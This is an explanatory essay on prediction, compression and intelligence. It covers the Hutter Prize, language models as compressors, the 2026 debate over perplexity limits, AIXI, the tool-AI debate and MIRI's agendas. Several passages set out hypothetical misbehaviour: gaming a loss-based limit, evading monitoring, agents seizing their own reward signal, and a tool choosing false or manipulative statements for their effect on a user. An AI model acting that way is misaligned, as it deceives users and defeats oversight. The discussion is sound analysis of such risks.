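In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026), the writer Gwern calculates how much text a larger model must compress to make up for its size. Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another and predicts better by 0.01 bits per byte of text. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at that rate the larger model has to process 800 trillion bytes, or 800 TB, before the savings cover its extra size. Hutter's file is 1 GB, which is 800,000 times smaller. On that file the same improvement saves 10 million bits, enough to offset at most 1.25 MB of extra model size.

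In principle, an entrant can get around the size rule by having the decompressor train a new network on the part of the file it has already recovered, so that the network's parameters never have to be included. Fabrice Bellard's program nncp works this way. According to Gwern, its second version trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 56 million parameters on a single graphics processor. Gwern reports that it beat cmix, the program from which the recent winners descend. But nncp exceeds Hutter's limits on hardware and time, so it is ineligible. The rules therefore exclude both networks that have already learned from other text, because of their size, and networks that could learn a great deal from this text, because of the hardware they need. Developers of language models rely on both kinds of learning at a very large scale.

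Gwern concludes that in twenty years the Prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, apart from giving other researchers two convenient test files. That seems a fair judgement of the contest, but the theory is not to blame. Solomonoff's penalty for long programs hardly matters on a long enough file, and his mixture has no limit on memory or running time. Hutter needed some limits so that volunteers could take part and judges could check their entries, and he chose a file that was large by the standards of 2006. Under those limits and with a file of that size, entrants won by writing small, ingenious programs.

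"Compression is intelligence" was therefore compatible with two very different research programmes. Researchers could look for cleverer short programs to compress a fixed file, or they could keep enlarging the network, the text and the computing budget. Finding out which would work requires experiments on how quickly a network's predictions improve as it grows. As early as 2006, Hutter accepted the first and third steps to the forecast, that prediction suffices for intelligence and that human text is adequate data, but his contest still rewarded the wrong kind of program.

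### Language models as compressors

Seventeen years after the Prize began, Hutter co-authored the paper that joined the two programmes, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023). It tested DeepMind's Chinchilla language models, connected to an arithmetic coder, on the same 1 GB of Wikipedia. It reported each result twice, first for the compressed data alone and then with the model's parameters added at two bytes each. The figures are percentages of the original size.

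| Compressor | Compressed data only | With the model's size added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gzip, a common general-purpose compressor | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | 10.2% | 1,410.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

In the first column, larger models compress better throughout, and the largest Chinchilla, at 8.3%, beats even the Prize record of 11.1% that Orav and Knoll set a year later. Hutter's rule also counts the size of the model, which completely reverses the ranking of the transformers. Under that rule, the best predictor in the table turns a 1 GB file into a 140 GB one. The 8.3% is somewhat flattering because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so the model may have memorised some passages, which the size rule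 is there to prevent.

Gwern's calculation can be used to estimate how much text Chinchilla would have to compress to beat the Prize record with its parameters counted. A compressed size of 8.3% is about 0.66 bits per byte, or 0.22 bits less than the record. Chinchilla's 140 GB of parameters come to 1.12 trillion bits, so at that rate the savings would match the size of the parameters after about 5 TB of text. Its developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is roughly the same amount. The comparison is crude, because Orav and Knoll tuned their program to Wikipedia and it would do worse on other text. Still, it suggests that a model more than a thousand times too large for Hutter's file is about the right size for a collection of text like the one it learned from.

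Delétang and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, which had been trained mainly on text, on images and audio. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. Chinchilla could adapt to the patterns in a picture from the bytes it had just processed. These figures again leave out the size of the model, but they are some evidence for Hutter's belief that a program which compresses human text very well will have picked up abilities useful for more than text.

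In *Lossless Data Compression by Large Models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Li, Huang and colleagues took the idea further with LMCompress, which uses large models to compress text, images, video and sound. It compressed images, sound and video to about half the size achieved by JPEG-XL, FLAC and H.264 respectively, and text to roughly a third of the size achieved by zpaq, a strong conventional compressor. The researchers conclude that the better a model understands data, the better it compresses them. The reported sizes leave out the model itself, which is reasonable for sending files, because sender and receiver need only one copy each and can use it indefinitely. But leaving out the model makes compression a less reliable test of understanding, since a model that has seen a file before can compress it without understanding it.

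A more direct test of Hutter's premise is whether models that compress better also do better at other things. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compared some thirty public language models and found that those that compressed text better had higher average scores on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, in an almost linear relationship. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, questioned whether the relationship is linear for programming, but compression would still be a useful guide to ability if the relationship were curved.

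### The dispute over perplexity

By late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was making Hutter's argument with an added emphasis on scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from "training a compressor" on a very large body of data. He treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent. He proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

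Perplexity is another way to express the average log-loss per token. A model that loses 3 bits per token on average has a perplexity of 2³, or 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Pachocki published the logarithm of this number, which is the average loss, for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI measured all of them on a fixed set of data from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. A model can't have memorised data it has never seen, so testing on held-out data deals with memorisation without penalising model size. Gwern recommends a similar fix for the Hutter Prize, which is to test entries on Wikipedia edits made after the entries were submitted.

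Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

A week after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with no one passing a limit before proving that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that their post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what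 would happen to those that did not. Altman and Brockman also called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this objection. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

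| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict almost equally well, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts better than all three but scores lower than o1 and o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees some minimum ability but sets no maximum.

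He also thinks the measure would be easy to game. A company under a limit could benefit from a worse score, whereas Hutter Prize entrants always want a better one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme trick. A developer could build a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero and so never uses it. The model's loss would become infinite at the first Z in the test data, which is the worst possible score. Auditors would catch this trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and it may not always be clear what counts as cheating.

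Kaplan also worries that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers the more dangerous stage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay, adds that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

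Pachocki had anticipated part of this. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that he names himself: advances outside pretraining, the problem of comparing companies, the weak link to practical tests, and the unknown floor below which loss can't fall. They would still welcome a limit as one part of a larger scheme.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much ability developers add without improving prediction, using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, these models' capability scores rose about half as fast as the scores of the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. This is a mixed result for the claim that prediction suffices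 for intelligence, because better prediction has brought large gains in ability, but so has training that leaves prediction unchanged.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the stages of training after pretraining. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has been improving quickly again. Some of the pattern may be an artefact, because the held-out dataset is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

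Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Yudkowsky seems to be right, and his remark applies to Hutter as much as to MIRI. The theorems about ideal prediction compare predictors in bits but give no way to convert bits into abilities. By Pachocki's figures, GPT-4 is 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's scale, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics is another 0.15 lower. A forecaster who was certain in 2014 that machines would keep getting better at predicting text still could not have calculated what either drop would bring.

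## Prediction as part of an agent, and prediction alone

To foresee large predictive models, even a forecaster who knew which abilities better prediction would bring also had to believe that a predictor can do important work without being part of an agent. The theory MIRI started from gives little support to that belief, because its model of perfect intelligence is AIXI, in which Solomonoff's predictor is only one of two parts.

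### How AIXI chooses an action

Legg describes Solomonoff induction as passive, because the predictions have no effect on what comes next. This is true of predicting the movements of the planets, or the stock market if the predictor doesn't have enough money to move it. In chess, however, each move a player makes changes what the opponent will do. In the late 1990s Hutter extended the theory to situations like chess by adding a rule for choosing actions.

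The agent and its environment take turns. On each turn the agent sends an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice on turn t as follows, with brackets after each symbol to show what it ranges over:

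aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the predictor. It runs over every program q that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question, past and future. As in Solomonoff induction, a program of length ℓ(q) gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), and programs that got the past wrong drop out. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until m turns ahead. Everything to the left of them is the planner. Working backwards from the last turn, it averages the total reward over what might happen after each action (Σ) and picks the action with the highest average (max).

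A toy example shows how much the planner adds. An agent has two buttons, and only two programs fit its experience so far.

| Program | Share of the weight | Left button pays | Right button pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 bits long | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 12 bits long | 20% | 1 | 4 |

If only one turn remains, the left button is worth 1 and the right button 0.8 on average, so AIXI presses left. If two turns remain, it presses right. That earns 0.8 on average and reveals which program is correct, so AIXI can press the better button on the second turn and earn an average of 1.6. The average total is 2.4, compared with 2 for pressing left twice. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the action changes only because the planner looks one turn further ahead.

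Solomonoff's guarantee of accurate prediction carries over to AIXI, but only for the actions the agent takes. As long as the agent in the example presses left, both programs predict perfectly and their weights never change. An agent could predict perfectly forever in this way while missing three quarters of the reward it could have had. Guarantees about behaviour are therefore harder to get. According to Legg, Hutter proved that AIXI's behaviour converges to the best possible wherever a general agent can achieve this. But there is no general result on how quickly it converges, as there is for Solomonoff's predictor, and researchers have shown that in some settings no such result is possible.

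Yudkowsky (2015) calls AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory" in his Arbital entry on it. AIXI is unrealistic, like the idealised objects in physics exercises, but he thinks nobody can understand the complicated cases without it. It also stands outside the world it acts on, which MIRI regarded as a serious flaw. Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at AIXI's core, so prediction was central to his picture of powerful AI, but as a means for an agent to achieve its goals.

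### A measure of intelligence that counts reward

Legg and Hutter turned the same theory into a definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward, capped at 1, that π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program describing that environment. Simple environments therefore count for more than complex ones. AIXI has the highest possible score. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue.

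Accurate prediction does not guarantee a good score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down on the next turn and earns sixteen times what resting on that turn would. All rewards halve each turn, so if resting now earns 1 unit, resting twice earns 1.5 units and climbing then sliding earns 8. An agent that predicts every reward correctly but looks only one turn ahead will rest forever. Legg and Hutter also describe an environment so complex that an agent could hardly predict anything in it, but where every action earns the maximum reward, so even the worst predictor gets the maximum score.

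Prediction earns points when the environment rewards it. In another of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Prediction is therefore one kind of task among many. A system that only output probabilities would have no score until someone decided how to treat them as actions.

Legg and Hutter allow that something without a goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but say that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. Language models make this hard to accept, because a model that has only been pretrained has no goal beyond predicting text, yet people can observe what it has learned and use it. Legg and Hutter's claim is true only if the person who uses the predictions counts as part of the agent.

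The definition has other critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein object that the highest-scoring agents would probably be those that seize control of their own observations and give themselves reward. They still call the measure "the type of formalization we are looking for", because it scores how well an agent achieves goals. Just before the objection, they remark that an intelligent agent has to act as well as predict. They wanted a better way to score agents, so a better predictor would have solved only part of their problem.

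### A small AIXI that learned Pac-Man

Veness, Hutter and their colleagues were the first to build a practical program directly from the AIXI formula. They replaced each of its two parts with something a computer could run.

For the predictor they adapted context-tree weighting, a 1995 method that also works as a data compressor. It predicts the next bit from the bits just before it. One possible rule uses only the last bit if that bit was a 1, and the last two bits otherwise. Each such rule can be drawn as a tree, and the program estimates a probability for the next bit at the end of each branch by counting how often each value followed. The method mixes the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth, initially giving larger trees less weight. This resembles Solomonoff's mixture on a smaller scale, with trees in place of programs. There are 458,330 possible trees of depth five or less,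 and each extra level roughly squares the number. A mathematical shortcut still allows the program to compute the mixture exactly, with work per bit that grows only in proportion to the depth.

The planner used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method then popular in programs that play Go. In Pac-Man, the largest test, the agent had four possible actions and received 24 bits of observation and reward each turn. About 2 × 10^31 futures were possible over the next four turns. Instead of examining them all, the agent simulated 500 per decision, drawing each from the predictor's probabilities and spending more of them on the actions with the best results so far.

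Veness and colleagues also tested their program on eight smaller tasks, where it matched or beat two rival learning programs. In one comparison they kept the predictor but replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which scored each action as if random actions would follow it. The last two columns give the average reward per turn.

| Task | Turns of experience | Tree search | Simpler planner |
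| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The choice of planner made a large difference in only one task, extended tiger, where one door hides a pot of gold and another a tiger. The agent can listen for the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up to open a door. An agent that imagines acting at random after standing up will expect to meet the tiger about as often as the gold, and the penalty for the tiger is more than three times the reward for the gold. The simpler planner scored about −1 per turn, the same as an agent would get by listening forever.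 On the other tasks it did nearly as well as the tree search, and Veness and colleagues suggest that for tasks this modest, an accurate model of the environment matters more than planning several steps ahead. This is some evidence that much of the difficulty of acting well lies in prediction, although even the simpler planner had to compare actions by their expected reward.

The Pac-Man agent received sixteen bits per turn about nearby walls, visible ghosts, and food it could see or smell, rather than a view of the maze. It learned to avoid running into walls, look for food and flee from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Veness and colleagues were optimistic about what more computing power would bring, but they thought it unrealistic to expect this version to cope with real images or sound.

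The predictor from this experiment would have been of little use without the planner. It predicted one agent's sensor readings in one game, and it learned only from that agent's own experience, which began with nearly random moves. A developer who pretrains a language model already has text recording other people's experience before training starts. AIXI's formula allows a history of that kind, but nothing in the formula would lead a reader to think of using one.

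### The argument over "tool AI"

MIRI argued publicly with Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, about whether powerful AI needed to be an agent. In May 2012, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend donating to it. One of his objections was that the Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, with contributions from Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, and Carl Shulman.

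Karnofsky defined tools and agents as programs that work in two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. A tool then reports the answer to its user, while an agent carries out the action. Unlike a pure sequence predictor, his tool therefore contains a planner as well as a predictor.

| System | Predicts | Compares actions by their results | Carries an action out |
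| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solomonoff induction | Yes | No | No |
| Karnofsky's tool | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIXI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A language model that has only been pretrained belongs in the first row. Neither side of the exchange discussed such a system, although much of their debate applies to it.

Karnofsky thought that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work, because nearly all existing software could run that way. He cited Google Search, Siri and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, which could list its candidate answers with their scores. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the software they interact with and forget the rest. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without a person's approval. He argued that in most cases asking a person is too much trouble or brings too little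 benefit. He added that no leading figure in AI, from John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky to Demis Hassabis, had treated tool AI as the obvious answer, so it was unfair to call the Institute negligent for not discussing it.

Karnofsky also sketched his tool in a few lines of code, one of which called a "prediction_function". He described this as a human-quality predictor running on better hardware, with more data than any person could process. This was the closest either he or Yudkowsky came to a large trained predictor. Yudkowsky objected that the sketch assumed four things nobody knew how to build: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to find good plans without checking every possible one, and a way to explain them. He particularly doubted that one simple predictive algorithm, copied from the brain and given more computing power, would produce better plans than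 people do. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians and programmers had needed about thirty years to find a method that solves any cube in at most twenty moves, and they had to write new programs to do it. A machine that outdid them would therefore have to do original computer science and write its own code.

He was right that it would need to write code, but he does not seem to have considered that a machine might learn to do so by predicting text that includes a lot of code, without anyone understanding the resulting algorithm. An older argument of his has a similar gap, because it assumes that the AI must do work that someone or something else could do. In an earlier essay that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think, which knowledge to acquire and how to improve itself. In pretraining,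 engineers choose the data and the training procedure improves the network, so the network needs no goals of its own for either job.

**Safety.** Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute ever switched on an agent it believed it had proved friendly, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent people had checked the proof. He argued that people could inspect a tool's reasoning and test its suggestions before acting on them, and that a tool would have no wants and so no reason to deceive anyone. Yudkowsky answered that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that trouble starts when someone has to specify mathematically which suggestions to make. If the program searches for plans that come with accurate predictions, it might tell a sick user that death is certain. The user might then despair and commit suicide, which would make the prediction accurate and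 eliminate the disease at no cost. If the program searches for statements that lead to good results, it might choose false ones. Checking the answers would not always help, because people may be unable to tell whether a proposed protein will fold as the machine predicts.

Yudkowsky's examples all involve a program that chooses its words for their effect on a reader. Pretraining does not select for this, because the training text is already written and no prediction can change it. The second stage of training, reinforcement learning, can select for it when developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. So his warning applies to today's chatbots mainly because of this second stage.

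*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints in full Karnofsky's responses to three arguments that a tool would not remain a tool. Some people had told him that general AI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He thought that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and come out as a better tool. Others worried that a tool would take dangerous actions to collect data. He replied that it would treat its data as given and could recommend collecting more. The third argument was that people would build agents deliberately, to gain power before their rivals did. He did not deny this, but said that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Institute's theories, so the remedy was security.

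Readers who commented on the reprinted objection found the last point harder to dismiss. One observed that "tools can be used to build agents", and another expected people to give machines more and more independence because it would make them faster and more capable. Karnofsky's definition supports these readers, because replacing "report" with "execute" turns his tool into an agent. Language models changed in roughly this way. For several years most people used them to produce text for people to read, and then developers connected them to other software and trained them to finish long tasks. Karnofsky's picture fitted the first period well. Yudkowsky's remarks about the drawbacks of asking a person explain why that period ended.

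Muehlhauser, who had read a draft of Karnofsky's post, commented that its complaints, including the one about tool AI, were either correct or not yet addressed by the Institute in clear argumentative writing. So by 2012 the Institute's leaders knew that their assumption of agency needed a defence. Yudkowsky defended it mainly by arguing that the work would hardly change, because designers of a planning oracle (his name for Karnofsky's tool) would also have to build a predictive model of the world and would need almost the same skills. This may explain why the 2014 agenda barely reflects the exchange, since someone who believes that tools and agents raise the same problems has little reason to forecast which will come first.

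### Imitating people as a safety measure

MIRI's 2016 agenda considers training a system to predict what people write, under the heading "Robust Human Imitation". In it, Taylor and colleagues also say that a system "has beliefs" about a subject if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, and "has goals" if it is optimising some objective. By these definitions, a predictor with no agent attached could have beliefs without goals.

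Taylor and colleagues turned to imitation because of a safety problem. Writing down a complete and correct goal for a powerful AI looked impossibly difficult. Teaching it one from examples was also risky, because it might learn a goal that matched the right one only in familiar cases. The AI could instead do whatever a trusted person would have done after some time to think. If this worked, the outcome should be no worse than if that person had the AI's abilities. But an AI with a strong incentive to find out what the person would have done might operate on the person's brain to do so. They therefore looked for a measurable score that rises whenever the imitation improves.

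Log-loss comes close to being such a score, and calculating it requires only a record of what the person wrote. But Taylor and colleagues also wanted a guarantee that the system would make no significant mistakes after some period, and a low average loss does not provide one. Suppose an imitator assigns a total probability of 1/1,000 to disastrous answers that the person would never give, and is otherwise perfect. Its average loss is only about 0.0014 bits per answer higher than without the flaw, but it would give about a thousand disastrous answers in a million.

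The two training methods that Taylor and colleagues suggested as possible solutions also had weaknesses. In a generative adversarial network, the imitator learns only what the second network can check. If that network can check grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical nonsense. Variational autoencoders can efficiently imitate a person only through computations that also run in reverse, which Taylor and colleagues considered a strict limitation. They called for more research on whether either method could handle difficult tasks.

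MIRI's 2016 agenda treats imitating people as a safety technique. MIRI labels the agenda "Error tolerance focus" on its research page, and in a talk on it, first author Jessica Taylor lists "Difficulty imitating human behavior" among six potential problems with highly capable systems. The agenda doesn't suggest that developers would first make machines capable by training them to imitate people. Taylor and colleagues treated imitating an engineer and training a machine to do engineering as alternatives, whereas developers of language models later did one after the other. Networks became capable enough to attempt engineering tasks by imitating millions of writers, and direct training on those tasks then became practical.

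MIRI had another reason not to work on large networks, even if it had expected them. On its research page, MIRI says that it focuses on approaches people can make transparent, and that for safety it would prefer an equation defining general intelligence to "an impressive but poorly-understood code kludge". By that standard, a network with billions of learned numbers was something to avoid. A preference about what to build affects which systems a research group spends its time imagining, though it is not evidence about what others will build.

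### Why a predictor of text can act without a planner

Language models can do useful work straight after pretraining because the human text they predict is largely a record of things people chose to do. A letter, a proof or a computer program consists of words its writer chose, so a network that predicts such text is predicting actions, and developers can have it act by sampling from its predictions. If the text so far is the first half of a competent program, a probable continuation is a competent second half. In AIXI, by contrast, the programs in the mixture take actions as inputs and predict observations and rewards. They never have to predict what the agent will do, because the planner decides that.

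Veness and colleagues came close to this idea in a side experiment. They trained a context-tree predictor on the actions their planner chose in the cheese maze, then used its predictions in place of random moves when the planner simulated possible futures. The agent's performance improved significantly. But the predictor copied the planner's own behaviour, and they used it only to help the planner. To do without a planner, they would have needed a large record of someone else acting well.

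Reinforcement learning later brought reward into the training of language models too, but AIXI uses reward differently. AIXI's predictions don't favor desirable outcomes, and a separate search finds the actions with the highest expected reward. In a language model, training on rewards changes the same parameters that produce the predictions, so that successful actions become more probable. Models that reason before answering compare alternatives in the text they generate, with no separate planner. AIXI is therefore a poor guide to how today's agents work internally, although it was a good guide to the kind of system developers would eventually want.

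Taken literally, the claim that a predictor is powerful by itself has not held up very well. The figures in Kaplan's reply to OpenAI show how much reinforcement learning raised the scores of models whose predictions hardly improved. Anyone who expected pure predictors to remain the strongest systems would have been wrong by 2025. But forecasting large predictive models required only the weaker claim that a predictor is worth building first because it is useful as it is and can be made into an agent later. That claim turned out to be true, but nobody in the 2012 exchange proposed it. Karnofsky's tool included a planner from the beginning, and Yudkowsky's reply was mostly about what could go wrong with the plans.

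## Where the ideal predictor fails, and why the agendas studied the failures

In its agendas, MIRI treated Solomonoff induction mainly as a theory to repair. Its researchers saw two large faults in it as a model of intelligence: the predictor stands outside the world it predicts, and it instantly works out everything that follows from its hypotheses. In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who had worked with them on related mathematics, described a further danger, that intelligent beings simulated within the predictor's hypotheses might manipulate its predictions.

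### A predictor outside its own world

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives MIRI's fullest account of the first fault. MIRI released the paper in January 2015 to support the 2014 agenda (*New report*, 2015). Soares credits Solomonoff with stating a complete problem, which required three choices. Each becomes difficult when the predictor is part of the world.

| Choice | Solomonoff's answer | Difficulty for a predictor inside its world |
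| --- | --- | --- |
| Which worlds are possible? | Every program | Only worlds that contain the predictor should count, and nobody has defined what it means for one program to contain another |
| How should one score predictions? | By log-loss on each observation | The world can change the predictor's workings, and the predictor can build new sensors or make the world easier to predict |
| How much weight should each world get? | Half as much for each extra bit | It is unclear how to measure simplicity over the restricted set of worlds |

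MIRI calls the problem of finding answers that work for such a predictor "naturalized induction". Limiting the predictor's size does not solve it. Soares imagines a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs up to a certain length and runs each for a limited number of steps per observation. With a length limit of 20 bits, there could be about a million programs, and at 1,000 steps each, the predictor might need a billion steps per observation. A program that simulates a world containing this predictor would have to carry out those billion steps too, which is far more than the 1,000 allowed. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence.

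The usual example of this failure in AIXI is an anvil falling on the computer that runs it. AIXI could learn from its observations that anvils flatten other computers. It could also consider that its observations might stop, since some programs in the mixture stop producing output. But it can't represent an anvil damaging its hardware and making it choose worse actions afterwards, because its planner assumes that it will keep choosing the best action every turn. It also has no experience of its own destruction to learn from, so it might drop the anvil on itself to see what happens. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not exist inside the game.

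In Soares's "Heating Up" game, thinking itself has consequences. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. Two agents could choose the same action and get different results because one used a cooler computer or a more efficient method. No environment in Hutter's framework can represent this game, because the environments respond only to an agent's actions and would have to give both agents the same reward.

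### Goals about diamonds

Soares's other main objection, which the agenda also raises, is that an agent like AIXI would take control of its own rewards. A sufficiently capable agent that is rewarded when its camera shows smiling people could put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens and make sure nobody moves it. Punishing the agent for such tricks would teach it to behave well only until it could take control of the rewards permanently.

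A designer might therefore want to give the agent a goal about the world itself. Soares uses the goal of making diamond, which seems as simple as possible. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But the agent's model of the world is a program that predicts its observations, and no part of that program needs to be labeled "carbon". Before anyone can score the outcome, they have to find the atoms in the model. Finding them is the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things a theory treats as existing.

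The agent may also change its theory of the world. Physicists once thought the world was Newtonian, and a machine that improved on present-day physics might replace atoms with something its designers had never heard of. Even a quantum mechanical model has nothing that exactly matches the little balls in a chemistry textbook, although it must contain something that behaves roughly like them. A goal defined in the old theory's terms would have to be translated into the new theory, with many borderline cases. MIRI lists an earlier paper that solves this problem for a limited class of models, but Soares considered the general problem open.

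A pure predictor does not have this problem. Its only task is to predict its observations, so it should be scored on them. Ontology identification matters when someone wants a system to pursue a goal in the world, which is why MIRI included it in the agenda.

### Knowing everything that follows

Solomonoff's mixture runs each program to find out what it predicts, however long this takes. The predictor can therefore be uncertain about which program describes the world, but never about what a given program will do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with a box that has one chute at the top and two at the bottom. The box contains a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate contraption of ramps and levers. Someone drops a ball into the top and wants to know which chute it will come out of. Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about which machine is in the box. But someone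 with the complete blueprints might still not know the answer, because tracing the ball's path takes too long. Ordinary probability theory does not account for this second kind of uncertainty, which is called logical uncertainty.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π to show why the ideal predictor fails. Suppose the digit is a 7. It then follows from the rules of arithmetic that the digit is a 7, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the facts that imply it. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not calculated the digit should instead give 7 a probability of about 10%.

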